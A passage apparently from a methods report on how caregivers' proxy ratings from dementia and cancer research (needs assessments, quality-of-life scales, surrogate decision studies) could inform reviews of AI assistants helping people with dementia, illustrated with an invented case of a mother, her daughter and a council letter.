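| Psychological distress | 16 | 22 | 19 | 30 | 0.59 |

Caregivers and care recipients agree more about distress than about daytime activities. Recipients' most common unmet need was psychological distress, while caregivers most often reported a need for activities. Caregivers reported unmet needs for activities and company about three times as often as recipients did. Recipients may not have noticed what they were missing, or they may have been content with quiet days that worried their families.

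Information is the most relevant need for AI, since giving information is most of what an assistant does. Caregivers and the people they cared for reported unmet information needs about equally often, but caregivers were more than twice as likely to say that the person needed information and was getting help with it. Miranda-Castillo and colleagues also cite a Chilean survey in which people with dementia named information as their most common unmet need, while caregivers named daytime activities. So a caregiver may think an explanation was good enough when the person who received it doesn't.

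In research that Miranda-Castillo and colleagues summarise, care-home staff rated more of residents' needs as met than relatives did, and relatives rated more as unmet. Residents rated fewer needs as met than either group. Staff were partly judging their own work, and a care home would be in a similar position if it judged an AI assistant it had chosen for its residents.

Some researchers resolve these differences by always using the caregiver's answers. *Identifying and Addressing Unmet Needs in Dementia*, a German study, did this in the ten cases where both people had responded, because people with dementia often report considerably fewer needs. So few cases hardly affected the results, but the reasoning is weak. A lower count is a fault only if the additional needs caregivers report are real, and the person receiving care can judge some of those needs best.

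### Why a met need is not a success

The number of met needs is a misleading score for how well help is working, as Wammes, Laws and colleagues (2023) show in *Self- and Proxy-Reported Met Needs in Persons with Dementia*. They studied 237 pairs and asked how each person's count of the recipient's met needs related to both people's quality of life.

Recipients who reported more met needs had a lower quality of life, and so did their caregivers. This makes sense if "met need" means "a problem that someone is helping with", because people with more problems have more for others to help with. Caregivers who counted more met needs also had a lower quality of life, but their counts showed no clear link with the recipients' quality of life (a coefficient of −0.025, against −0.200 for the recipients' own counts).

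The caregiver's count may partly measure how much work the caregiver is doing. Or people in low spirits may give gloomier answers to every question, which would tie each person's count to their own quality of life. The study can't separate these two explanations. Either way, a caregiver's list of needs that an AI is helping with is poor evidence of how the recipient's life is going.

A reviewer of AI help should therefore start from a particular need and ask whether it changed from unmet to met. On Monday the mother needed to find out what the council wanted and send back its form. By Tuesday she had an explanation, but the form was blank, so the need was still unmet.

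Another gap in the CANE for AI reviewers is that it doesn't show who met the need. *Is there equity in initial access to formal dementia care in Europe?*, which used the CANE, counted a need as met if either informal or formal care provided for it. This is sensible for judging whether someone is all right, but if the daughter fills in the form on Wednesday, the need is met whether the assistant told her which form to look for or contributed nothing. Reviewers should follow up by asking the caregiver who or what dealt with the problem. She can usually answer, especially if she dealt with it herself.

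### The ASCOT proxy questionnaire

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a British questionnaire about whether care services improve people's lives. It covers control over daily life, occupation, social life, safety, personal cleanliness, food and drink, the home, and dignity. Each area has four levels. The highest, "ideal state", means the person has what they want. The second, "no needs", means things are adequate but not as the person would like. The third is "some needs", and the lowest is "high-level needs", which have consequences for health.

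In *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*, Rand, Caiels and colleagues (2017) adapted the toolkit for caregivers. They asked 13 care workers and 12 relatives to think aloud as they filled in drafts. In each area, the proxy version asks caregivers for their own view and for the answer they think the person they care for would give. Every question also has a comment box. Care workers had been reluctant to answer for someone else, and had said they would be more comfortable if they could explain a poor rating.

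In earlier interviews, caregivers found it hard to distinguish the top two levels, adequate and ideal. The difference depends on what the person wants, which a caregiver can't see even when the question is about something visible, such as whether the kitchen is clean. Similarly, a daughter may be able to tell that an AI's explanation was good enough for her mother to act on, but not whether it was the kind her mother likes.

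Rand and colleagues also tried more objective wording in the first draft. They replaced "feeling" safe with "being" safe, and things the person "values and enjoys" with things the person "wants to do". They knew this conflicted with ASCOT's aim of judging a person's life by their own preferences. A mother can be safe but feel frightened, so a caregiver who answers the easier question of whether she is safe hasn't answered whether she feels safe. It is better to keep both questions and ask the recipient the one about feeling wherever possible.

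The dignity question is meant to cover how care staff treat people, but during development of the original self-report version, some respondents took it to be about how needing help made them feel. The developers added a separate question for that. The same distinction matters for AI help. An old man who dislikes asking a phone about his pills may be upset at needing to ask or at being talked down to, and only the second is a fault in the assistant.

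### Rating the quality of care

Caregivers also rate services directly, which is similar to rating an assistant. *Differences between proxy and patient assessments of cancer care experiences and quality* (Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues, 2017) compared ratings from patients with cancer with ratings from proxies who answered for other patients. After adjustment for differences between the groups, proxies rated medical care 1.3 points higher than patients did, nursing 2.8 points lower and the coordination of care 3.0 points lower. The two groups' ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly.

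These gaps are small and may not all be bias. The proxies spoke for different patients from those who answered for themselves. Their patients were often too ill to answer, and may really have had worse nursing. Coordination may also look worse to the relative who makes the phone calls. But the design includes patients who can't answer for themselves, whom matched-pair studies leave out. Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy and patient reports of health-related quality of life*, found that proxies gave lower scores than patients for both physical and mental health. The gap was about the same size for each, another result that the rule about visible things doesn't predict.

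Comparisons between services could be misleading if some rely on proxies more than others, according to the 2017 paper. The share of proxies ranged from 6 to 28 per cent across its study sites. Given the 3.0-point gap on coordination, this difference in shares alone would make the site with the most proxies look about 0.7 points worse than the site with the fewest. The effect is small, but it would be larger in a comparison between an AI assistant for the general public and one for people with dementia, because caregivers might provide nearly all the ratings for the second.

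Proxies are less reliable when a rating of care depends on a symptom. *Potential impact of proxy reports for symptom experience and care quality*, a 2023 paper on advanced cancer, advises caution with proxy evaluations of symptom management, particularly when they are used to judge a provider's performance. A relative can see whether a nurse came when called, but judging whether the morphine was enough requires knowing how much pain the patient still felt. Similarly, a caregiver is better able to say whether an AI answered when the patient asked than whether it calmed her down, because the second question depends on how she felt.

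Proxies and patients gave similar answers overall to a question about control. *Patient and proxy reports regarding the experience of treatment decision-making* found that 65 per cent of proxies and 63 per cent of patients said the patient had played the part they wanted in decisions about cancer treatment. Similar totals don't prove that an individual proxy would give the same answer as the patient, and adjusting for health widened the gap slightly. A reviewer who wants to know whether an assistant took a decision away from the person it was helping can ask a caregiver who was present, but should still ask that person first.

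### Questions for the invented case

The table sorts questions about the mother's Monday by who can answer them. It is adapted from the health research, and nobody has tested these questions on users of AI. The daughter's questions cover things she has seen or can go and look at, and each allows "don't know" as an answer. The table leaves out "Was the assistant helpful?" because nobody in it could answer the whole question alone.

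| Question | Who should answer | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| What day is on the appointment card? | Daughter, from observation | Thursday, so the assistant gave the wrong day |
| Is Monday's tablet still in the pill box? | Daughter, from observation | That it has gone, but not when or whether her mother took it |
| Has anyone filled in and posted the council's form? | Daughter, from observation | Whether the need is met; worth asking again before the end of the month |
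| If so, who did it, and what prompted them? | Daughter, from observation | Whether the assistant contributed |
| Did your mother get to the eye clinic, and who made sure of it? | Daughter, after Thursday | Whether she got there because of the assistant or in spite of it |
| Did she ring you about the letter? | Daughter, from observation | A possible sign of worry, though silence doesn't prove calm |
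| Does this letter worry you? | Mother, with the letter in front of her | How she feels at that moment |
| Was the explanation easy to follow? | Mother, straight after the conversation | Her experience, but not whether she understood correctly |
| Did you mind the way it spoke to you? | Mother, straight after the conversation | Whether the assistant's manner upset her |
| Was it safe to take the tablet at four o'clock? | Pharmacist, who needs the medicine's name and dose | Whether the advice was right |
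| Should the assistant have asked which tablet it was? | Pharmacist | Whether the advice was careless even if it did no harm |
| Is the housing review routine, and what happens if the form is late? | Housing adviser or the council | Whether the reassurance was justified |

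## Asking for the caregiver's own view or the person's

By Tuesday evening the mother doesn't remember Monday's explanation of the council's letter, so she can't say how well she followed it. If the reviewer still wants to know, someone else has to infer it, probably the daughter. The reviewer can ask the daughter what she herself thinks (an own-view question) or what she thinks her mother would answer (an as-the-person question). In health research, as-the-person questions usually bring caregivers' answers closer to recipients' on average, but agreement stays low with either wording.

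### Two gaps between three answers

Much of the research on this choice uses a framework that the health researchers Pickard and Knight proposed in 2005. It compares three answers to the same question: the recipient's own answer, the caregiver's prediction of that answer, and the caregiver's own view. The inter-rater gap is the difference between the recipient's answer and the caregiver's prediction, and the intra-proxy gap is the difference between that prediction and the caregiver's own view.

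*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2012 study in which Bosboom and colleagues gave the QOL-AD, a quality-of-life questionnaire on which higher scores are better, to people with Alzheimer's disease and their family carers. The people with Alzheimer's rated their own quality of life at 34.7 on average. Their carers averaged 32.1 when predicting those ratings and 29.5 when giving their own view. The predictions were therefore 2.6 points below the self-ratings, and the carers' own views were another 2.6 points lower. Each gap was about half the standard deviation of the self-ratings.

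The first 2.6 points are the carers' error in predicting what recipients would say. The other 2.6 are a difference of opinion that the carers knew about, since they expected recipients' ratings to be better than the carers' own. If the researchers had asked only for the carers' own view, they would have found a gap of 5.2 points and couldn't have told how much of it came from wrong predictions.

Kinchin argues that researchers should collect the caregiver's own view and the person's separately, because the caregiver's observations can add something the person's answer leaves out. A daughter who says "she'd tell you she's fine, but I don't think she is" has given the reviewer two pieces of information, which a single rating would merge.

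### Which wording comes closer to the recipient's answer

Engel and colleagues pooled 96 studies in which people with dementia and their caregivers rated the person's quality of life on the same questionnaire. They took 635 pairs of average scores from these studies, with one score in each pair from people with dementia and the other from caregivers. One study could supply many pairs, for different dates, groups or parts of a questionnaire. Because the questionnaires have different scales, they divided the difference between the two scores in each pair by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread.

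Recipients rated their lives 0.532 standard deviations higher than caregivers did when caregivers gave their own view (95 per cent confidence interval 0.456 to 0.609), and 0.250 higher when caregivers answered as they thought the person would (0.116 to 0.384). The table breaks these figures down, with the number of observations in brackets. A negative figure means that caregivers gave the higher rating.

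| Group | Own-view questions | As-the-person questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 (501) | 0.250 (62) |
| Family caregivers | 0.556 (418) | 0.228 (46) |
| Paid caregivers | 0.446 (64) | 0.232 (8) |
| Mild dementia | 0.389 (26) | −0.085 (3) |
| Moderate dementia | 0.736 (24) | −0.128 (2) |
| Severe dementia | 1.277 (4) | 0.534 (1) |

When caregivers are asked for their own view, the difference more than triples between mild and severe dementia, although the severe figure comes from only four observations. When they are asked to answer as the person would, the figures for all levels of severity come from six observations in total. Engel and colleagues suggest that people with early dementia may be so aware of their losses that they rate their lives more harshly than relatives expect. That is possible, but five observations of mild and moderate dementia are too few to establish that they do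 rate their lives more harshly.

The comparison of family and paid caregivers also gives only weak evidence that relatives are better than staff at putting themselves in the person's place. Engel and colleagues think they may be, because relatives' predictions came closer to recipients' answers, but the two figures, 0.228 and 0.232, are almost the same, and the interval for paid caregivers runs from −0.222 to 0.685.

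A bigger problem is that the two columns draw mostly on different questionnaires. Of the 501 own-view observations, 478 came from versions of the QOL-AD, in which caregivers give their own view. Of the 62 as-the-person observations, 36 came from versions of the DEMQOL, in which caregivers answer as the person would. Part of the difference between 0.532 and 0.250 could therefore come from the topics the questionnaires cover.

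The DEMQOL is also the one questionnaire on which caregivers scored higher than recipients, 94.3 against 92.2 on average. Its caregiver version has a few more questions than the recipient version, which may raise its totals. Averaging results that differ in opposite directions cancels out some of the differences, so the pooled gap looks smaller than the gaps in individual studies.

Comparing the two wordings on the same questionnaire avoids much of this problem. On the EQ-5D-3L, a general health questionnaire on which 1 is full health, the average gap was 0.17 when caregivers gave their own view and 0.08 when they answered as the person. On the QOL-AD, the gaps were 4.18 and 4.30 points. This tiny difference in the other direction is weak evidence, since the second figure comes from four observations in three studies. Bosboom and colleagues used the QOL-AD both ways with the same caregivers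 and found that they came closer to the person's ratings when predicting them than when giving their own view.

Only one other study in the review asked the same caregivers both ways. In 2016, Leontjevas and colleagues found an average EQ-5D-3L score of 0.609 from recipients, 0.555 when caregivers predicted the recipients' answers, and 0.492 when caregivers gave their own view. These two studies are better evidence for the effect of wording than the pooled figures, because each asked the same caregivers the same questions.

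Individual caregivers can still predict poorly when the average gap is small. Six studies in the review reported intraclass correlations (ICCs), which measure how closely each caregiver's ratings match those of the person they care for. The pooled ICC was 0.26 (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.35) for own-view questions and 0.36 (0.23 to 0.49) for as-the-person questions. The intervals overlap, and both figures indicate poor agreement. As-the-person wording may remove much of a group's tendency to give low ratings, but one caregiver's prediction is still a weak guide to what the person would say.

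### Relatives who answered both ways

Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, tested the two wordings in ten Australian care homes. They asked 63 residents to rate their own quality of life on the QOL-ACC and asked one relative of each resident to fill it in twice, once with each wording. Twenty-two residents had no cognitive impairment and 41 had mild to moderate impairment.

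The relatives' two forms differed only in the instruction. The own-view form asked for the box that "best describes your relative/friend's quality of life TODAY", while the as-the-person form asked for the box that their relative or friend would choose.

| Who answered | Average score | Agreement with residents |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.768 | |
| Relatives, own view | 0.666 | 0.507 |
| Relatives, as the resident | 0.642 | 0.557 |

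On this scale, 1 is full quality of life and 0 is as bad as being dead. Agreement is a concordance coefficient, which works much like an ICC. On average, the relatives' predictions were further from the residents' answers than the relatives' own views were, yet the predictions agreed slightly better with those answers. This can happen because the average difference shows only whether relatives as a group rate too low, while the coefficient also depends on whether the relatives of contented residents give higher ratings than the relatives of unhappy ones.

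Neither difference between the wordings is large enough to rely on. The difference between the relatives' two averages could easily be chance (p = 0.10), and the confidence intervals for agreement overlap almost completely. With both wordings, about 95 per cent of the differences between resident and relative fell within a range more than 0.85 wide, which is over half the length of the scale.

Cognitive impairment doesn't explain the disagreement either. Agreement was no better for residents without impairment (0.466 and 0.537) than for those with it (0.523 and 0.563), although these groups were small.

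The order of the forms may have affected the result. Every relative gave their own view first, then answered questions from another questionnaire, then predicted the resident's answers. Some may have adjusted their own answers a little instead of starting again from the resident's point of view. Eleven of the 63 relatives also said they rarely or never visited, and some filled in the forms up to a week after the resident did.

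Research on cancer patients suggests that whether to ask for the caregiver's own view or the person's depends on the subject. *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking* summarises studies in which carers agreed more closely with patients about emotions and diarrhoea when asked to answer as the patient would, and about thinking and carrying out everyday roles when asked for their own view. The finding on emotions fits the idea that predicting the person's answer helps most with inner states, but the finding on diarrhoea doesn't. A wording that worked for a question about worry may not work for one about understanding.

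### Whether caregivers answer the question they are asked

Answering as the person would is harder than it looks. PSSRU, a British social care research unit, describes it as reconstructing the person's internal mental state and then answering from that state. A caregiver who finds this too difficult can give their own opinion instead, and the completed form will look the same.

Rand and colleagues interviewed caregivers about the caregiver version of ASCOT, the social care questionnaire that asks for both the caregiver's own view and the person's. The caregivers could generally tell the two apart and found it acceptable to give both, even on subjective matters. But following an instruction through a whole questionnaire alone is harder than understanding it in an interview, and *Carers' interpretation* reports that, as of April 2026, its researchers knew of no evidence on how far caregivers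 do so.

Caregivers don't agree on which wording is more useful. Dagne and colleagues asked them which viewpoint would help most when they talk to health professionals. For pain in dementia, 11 of 29 chose to answer as the person, 7 chose their own view and 10 said either would do. For physical function, 13 of 33 said either would do. For the symptoms of multiple sclerosis, a disease that usually leaves people able to speak for themselves, the most common answer was the caregiver's own view, chosen by 19 of 55. None of these was a majority, and the samples are too small to rank the options.

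Carers who preferred to answer as the person said that this kept the person included. Those who preferred to give their own view said they could add things the person had missed, and some didn't believe they could report from anyone else's viewpoint. If a reviewer asks carers in this last group to answer as the person, they will probably give their own view, which will then be mistaken for the person's.

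According to Dagne and colleagues, EuroQol, which publishes the EQ-5D questionnaires, now supplies only the own-view version for caregivers and requires permission to use the version that asks for the person's view. A reviewer who borrows a ready-made form may therefore choose a viewpoint without noticing. Researchers often fail to record which viewpoint they asked for. In 18 of the studies that Engel and colleagues reviewed, it was unclear which wording the caregivers had answered.

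### How well people predict another person's choices

To answer as the person would, caregivers have to be able to predict the person's view. The largest body of evidence on this comes from medical decisions. When a patient is too ill to decide on a treatment, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers describe an imaginary illness to patients who can still answer and ask what treatment they would want. They separately ask the surrogate to guess the patient's answer.

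*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those who had the role by default as next of kin.

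A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found similar accuracy in scenarios involving cognitive impairment. The median was 71 per cent, and the middle half of the results fell between 64 and 75 per cent. In one of the reviewed studies, accuracy ranged from 17 to 97 per cent depending on the scenario.

Percentages like these can make surrogates look better than they are. A 2013 study with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

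Kappa adjusts for agreement expected by chance. Since 97.5 per cent of patients and 97.5 per cent of surrogates said yes, the two would match by chance in about 95.1 per cent of pairs. Actual agreement was 0.9 percentage points higher, out of a possible 4.9, which gives a kappa of 0.18. In a scenario about joining a trial, where patients were more divided, kappa was −0.02, no better than chance.

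The same thing can happen with ratings of AI help. If nine in ten recipients say an assistant was easy to follow, a caregiver who always predicts "easy to follow" will be right nine times in ten but will miss everyone the assistant confused, who are the people the reviewer most needs to find.

### Why predictions go wrong

One source of error is projection, which means assuming that someone else wants what you would want. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) combined interviews with a questionnaire about life-sustaining treatment. Participants believed that decisions for their partners should follow their partners' wishes, but they could not entirely put their own wishes aside. The researchers add that some errors may come from differences in how much risk people accept, so a surrogate can try to follow a partner's wishes and still choose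 differently than the partner would.

Projection, or guessing another person's view from one's own, often gives the right answer when the two people want much the same things, as some couples do. It fails when they differ, and a daughter and her mother with dementia may experience an AI's explanation very differently. If the daughter finds it clear, she may assume that her mother did too. A caregiver's strain or low mood can also affect their answers.

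The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found no improvement, but the dementia review includes two older studies that found one. In the first, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were markedly more accurate, although families who have these discussions may also differ in other ways. In the second, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team.

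*I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, summarises research in which discussion seemed to make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" but not clearly more accurate. If this carries over to AI help, a daughter who has talked to her mother about the assistant may sound surer of her predictions without making better ones.

These studies have limits as a guide to AI help. Nearly all the scenarios concern treatments to save or prolong life, which people rarely have to choose between, and a patient's own answer about an imaginary coma may change. Whether someone followed an explanation is a more familiar question, and the caregiver may have seen that person read letters for years. But surrogates in these studies were predicting considered preferences, while a person's reaction to one AI answer may depend on how tired they were.

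### Predicting preferences with statistics and AI

If relatives guess a patient's wishes from their own, someone with no wishes in the matter might guess better. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they will otherwise refuse it.

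The rule, which used no information about the individual patient, was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Both figures are higher than the 68 per cent in the larger review, probably because these scenarios were easier, and many involved well-known situations such as a coma. When a scenario gave no odds, the researchers had to interpret the rule, so they took gloomy descriptions to predict refusal and hopeful ones to predict consent. Even so, relatives who knew the patient were not measurably more accurate than a rule based on what most people would want.

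The rule is a forerunner of proposals to have algorithms predict what patients would choose, though it was not itself AI. A 2022 interview study, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, asked 26 people who had acted as surrogates about such tools. Twenty-one supported the idea, though a common view was that surrogates should keep control of the decision. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than trying to work out what the patient would have chosen. The study recorded attitudes and did not measure accuracy, but those five show that a caregiver may object on principle to being asked to answer as the person would.

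*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people agreed with an AI that tried to speak for them. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 told an AI agent about their values, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios about serious illness. In each one, they chose whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, then read the AI's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed.

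The paper's headline figure is 86.7 per cent agreement, or 65 of 75 decisions. That includes nine decisions in which the AI recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person agreed with it after reading its reasons. The AI correctly predicted the person's first choice in the other 56, or 75 per cent of all decisions.

Choosing the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions, or 71 per cent, although this would have required seeing the answers first. Personal information about the patients therefore gave the AI an advantage of only three decisions. The system ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model several generations old by the end of 2026, so a current model might do better. No relatives made predictions in the study, so we can't conclude from the AI's 75 per cent that it beats human surrogates, whose 68 per cent came from different scenarios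 and different patients.

The nine changed answers matter more for a reviewer than the accuracy figure. Those people may have learned something from the AI's reasoning, or they may have given up a choice that suited them because the explanation was fluent. Either way, an answer given after reading the AI's reasoning is no longer an independent check on that reasoning. If a reviewer uses an AI to predict how a recipient would rate some help, the recipient and the caregiver should both answer before they see the prediction. An assistant should not predict the rating of its own advice, because it would then be evaluating itself.

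### Two wordings for the council letter

The reviewer wants to know how well the mother understood the assistant's explanation. Both wordings below offer the answers "not at all", "partly", "fully", and "don't know". The wordings are adapted from the health questionnaires, and nobody has tested them on caregivers of people who use AI.

| | Own-view question | As-the-person question |
|---|---|---|
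| Wording | How well do **you think** your mother understood the assistant's explanation of the council's letter? | How well **would your mother say** she understood the assistant's explanation of the council's letter? |
| What the daughter has to do | Judge her mother's understanding from what she has seen | Predict which answer her mother would choose |
| Purpose | To find out whether her mother needs more help with the letter | To estimate the missing rating of her mother's experience |
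| Best check on the answer | Ask her mother what the letter requires her to do | Her mother's own rating, taken straight after the conversation |

Suppose the daughter answers "partly" when asked for her own view, because the form is still blank, and "fully" when asked to answer as her mother would, because her mother always says she has understood official letters. The two answers are compatible, and together they suggest that the explanation left her mother confident about something she had only partly understood. This is a worse result than open confusion, because a confused person might have phoned someone to ask.

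If the reviewer had asked only the as-the-person question, the assistant would have received a good rating and the form might have stayed on the table. The mother felt that she had understood, but the reviewer would have recorded the opposite by asking only for the daughter's own view and treating it as her mother's experience. The own-view question is better for judging uptake, and the as-the-person question is better for judging experience. Neither can show whether the assistant read the letter correctly.

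For a single family, answering both questions takes the daughter a few seconds. With many families, the reviewer can ask the own-view question first for half of them and second for the rest, to see whether the order changes the answers. Hutchinson and colleagues did not do this. The reviewer should report the two sets of answers separately. If caregivers judged one assistant from their own viewpoint and another from the recipient's, a difference in ratings could come entirely from the wording. Bosboom and colleagues found that changing the viewpoint moved the same carers' average by half a standard deviation.

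Kinchin also suggests teaching caregivers how a person with dementia sees things while that person can still answer. To apply this to AI help, the daughter could predict how her mother will rate several conversations, then compare her predictions with her mother's actual ratings. If she gets half of them wrong, the reviewer will know not to rely on her predictions later, when her mother can no longer correct them.

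## Choosing which caregiver to ask

The daughter in the invented case is the obvious person to ask about her mother, because she visits most evenings. Another recipient may have a husband, two sons and a home-care nurse, who would probably not all agree. Health researchers have measured how ratings vary with the caregiver's mood, job, family tie to the recipient and amount of contact with them. Most of the effects are modest, and some change direction between studies. All the figures concern quality of life or health, not AI help.

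### Time spent with the person

Researchers set very different minimums for how much contact a caregiver must have with the person. According to Lapin and colleagues, the QOL-AD dementia questionnaire calls for a caregiver who lives with the person or spends time with them every day. In *The use of the EQ-5D as a measure*, Orgeta, Edwards and colleagues (2014) accepted family carers with at least four hours of contact a week. In *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures*, Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019) accepted relatives who visited a care home once a fortnight. These minimums appear to be working rules rather than cut-offs based on measurement.

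Caregivers who have too little contact with the person may leave questions blank. *Challenges and Recommendations for Proxy Reporting in Aging Research* describes a study of women aged 65 and over after surgery for a broken thigh bone. Proxies did not answer most of the questions about what the women could do, perhaps because only about a third of the proxies lived with them.

Living together doesn't guarantee closer agreement, though. *Quality of life in dementia* (Arons, Krabbe and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of everyday functioning in which proxies who lived with patients or helped them with daily tasks disagreed with them more. This may be because people who need a live-in helper have more difficulties, which leaves more to disagree about.

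The quality of the relationship probably matters too, but it is harder to measure than hours. Rand and colleagues cite evidence that differences between types of proxy, such as relatives and professionals, may really come from how near, intimate and frequent the contact is, but they don't quantify any of the three.

The time of day a caregiver is present can matter as much as the number of hours. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, reviewed 17 papers and found that staff gave lower ratings to residents with challenging behaviour, while relatives did not. They suggest that relatives may miss this behaviour because it often happens during washing and dressing. Similarly, a daughter who comes in the evening sees the post on the table, but not what her mother does when she asks the assistant about her tablet at four in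 the afternoon.

### Spouses and adult children

Spouses tend to rate the health of people with dementia higher than adult children do. Orgeta and colleagues compared 344 married couples with 95 pairs of a parent and an adult child, using the EQ-5D, on which 1 is full health. People with dementia rated themselves about the same in both groups, at 0.75 in the couples and 0.74 in the parent-child pairs. Spouses rated them at 0.61, which was 0.14 below the self-ratings, and adult children rated them at 0.51, which was 0.23 below.

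Some of that difference may be real. The parents in the study were about six years older than the husbands and wives and had more trouble with daily activities, which the comparison didn't adjust for. But Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, found that spouses of people in English care homes also gave higher ratings, after adjusting for dementia severity and symptoms such as agitation.

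Spouses' answers also matched recipients' answers slightly better than adult children's did in Orgeta and colleagues' data. The ICC was 0.36 for spouses and 0.21 for adult children, but the confidence intervals overlap and both figures indicate poor agreement. On pain, adult children agreed with recipients more than spouses did, with a kappa of 0.38 against 0.20. Hussain and colleagues advise researchers to prefer a spouse to a son or daughter when the person lives at home, partly because a spouse is more likely to live there too. One of their three datasets comes from the trial that Orgeta and colleagues used, so their advice is not fully independent of Orgeta and colleagues' findings.

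### The caregiver's own mood and circumstances

Arons and colleagues tested whether caregivers project their own lives onto the person they care for. They followed 175 people living at home with newly diagnosed dementia, along with a caregiver for each, usually a spouse or child. Interviewers saw the two separately at the start, after six months and after a year. Caregivers gave their own view of the patient's health and also rated their own health and quality of life.

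When caregivers rated health on a scale from 0 to 100, those who rated their own higher also tended to rate the recipient's higher, with correlations of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.20 at the three interviews. On the five specific questions of the EQ-5D, about matters such as walking and washing, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.13 and could have been due to chance. The caregiver's own health seems to affect an overall rating more than the answer to a concrete question.

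The researchers then looked for the caregiver traits that predicted ratings on the 100-point scale. Three stood out:

| Caregiver trait | Change in the rating of the recipient's health |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | 1.9 points higher |
| Own life as a whole rated one step better, on a four-step scale | 5.8 points higher |
| Own finances rated one step better, on a four-step scale | 5.5 points lower |

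Age may explain part of the difference between spouses and children. Spouses in Orgeta and colleagues' study were on average 19 years older than adult children, which would account for nearly 4 points. The finding on money is odd, and Arons and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. They tested 15 traits in each of two models, so one or two of the links they found may be due to chance. In the other model, which used the EQ-5D questions, only age and the caregiver's ability to do things for fun predicted the ratings.

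Arons and colleagues conclude that caregivers project their own quality of life onto their ratings of the patient, but the study design can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation. Looking after someone who is very ill makes the caregiver's own life worse, so an accurate caregiver would also rate both lives low. The models included nothing about the patient's condition that could have tested this. They explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, which Arons and colleagues take as a sign that the bias is small compared with the effect of the patient's real state. But the unexplained variation also includes random error.

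The evidence on strain is just as hard to interpret. In a care-home study in the 2017 review, staff distress was associated with much lower ratings of residents by staff (a coefficient of −10.54) and also with lower ratings by relatives (−4.64), even though the distress was among staff. This suggests that staff ratings were lower partly because residents really were doing badly, and that the staff's own distress may explain the rest.

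Orgeta and colleagues measured carers' stress and general distress and found that neither predicted the carers' ratings once they adjusted for the recipient's mood and daily functioning. But carers had supplied the ratings of functioning and some of the information about mood. If strain made them judge everything more negatively, the adjustment would have hidden its effect on their ratings.

### Relatives and paid carers

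On average, relatives and care-home staff give similar ratings of residents' quality of life. The 2017 review pooled four studies covering 1,290 people and found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.19). Both groups' ratings are well below residents' own: in *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life*, staff ratings were 7.8 points lower on the QOL-AD and relatives' ratings were 7.2 points lower.

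But raters whose averages are similar can still disagree about individuals. Robertson and colleagues (2019) compared 1,054 pairs of ratings, each from a staff member and a relative of the same resident. The correlation was only 0.35. Relatives called the resident's quality of life "poor" in 28 per cent of cases, and staff did so in 10.7 per cent.

Findings differ on which group of caregivers gives ratings closer to the recipient's own. In *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 382 people with dementia receiving care at home in Japan, 248 family caregivers and 124 home-care nurses. The nurses' ratings were closer to the self-reports than the families' ratings were. Griffiths and colleagues found the reverse in English care homes.

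| Study | Where recipients lived | Relatives and self-report | Paid carers and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakka and colleagues (correlation) | At home | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Griffiths and colleagues (correlation) | Care homes | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Hussain and colleagues (ICC) | At home and in care homes; staff figure from care homes only | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The Japanese result is weaker than it looks. If each nurse rated one person, a difference as large as the one between 0.24 and 0.35 would occur by chance about one time in four. The recipients and the proxies also filled in different questionnaires, which limits how closely their answers could match. Sakka and colleagues report significant correlations for spouses (0.26) and biological children (0.20) but not for children-in-law (0.22). The in-law correlation is higher than the one for biological children, so it probably missed significance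 because there were fewer in-laws.

The English result is less likely to be chance, but the relatives and staff did not rate the same set of residents. Self-reports could be compared with relatives' ratings for only 81 residents, and with staff ratings for 377. Hussain and colleagues' staff figure comes from the same trial, so it doesn't confirm the finding independently. Relatives in that trial were better than staff at telling more contented residents from less contented ones, but they gave lower ratings and were worse at judging the overall level.

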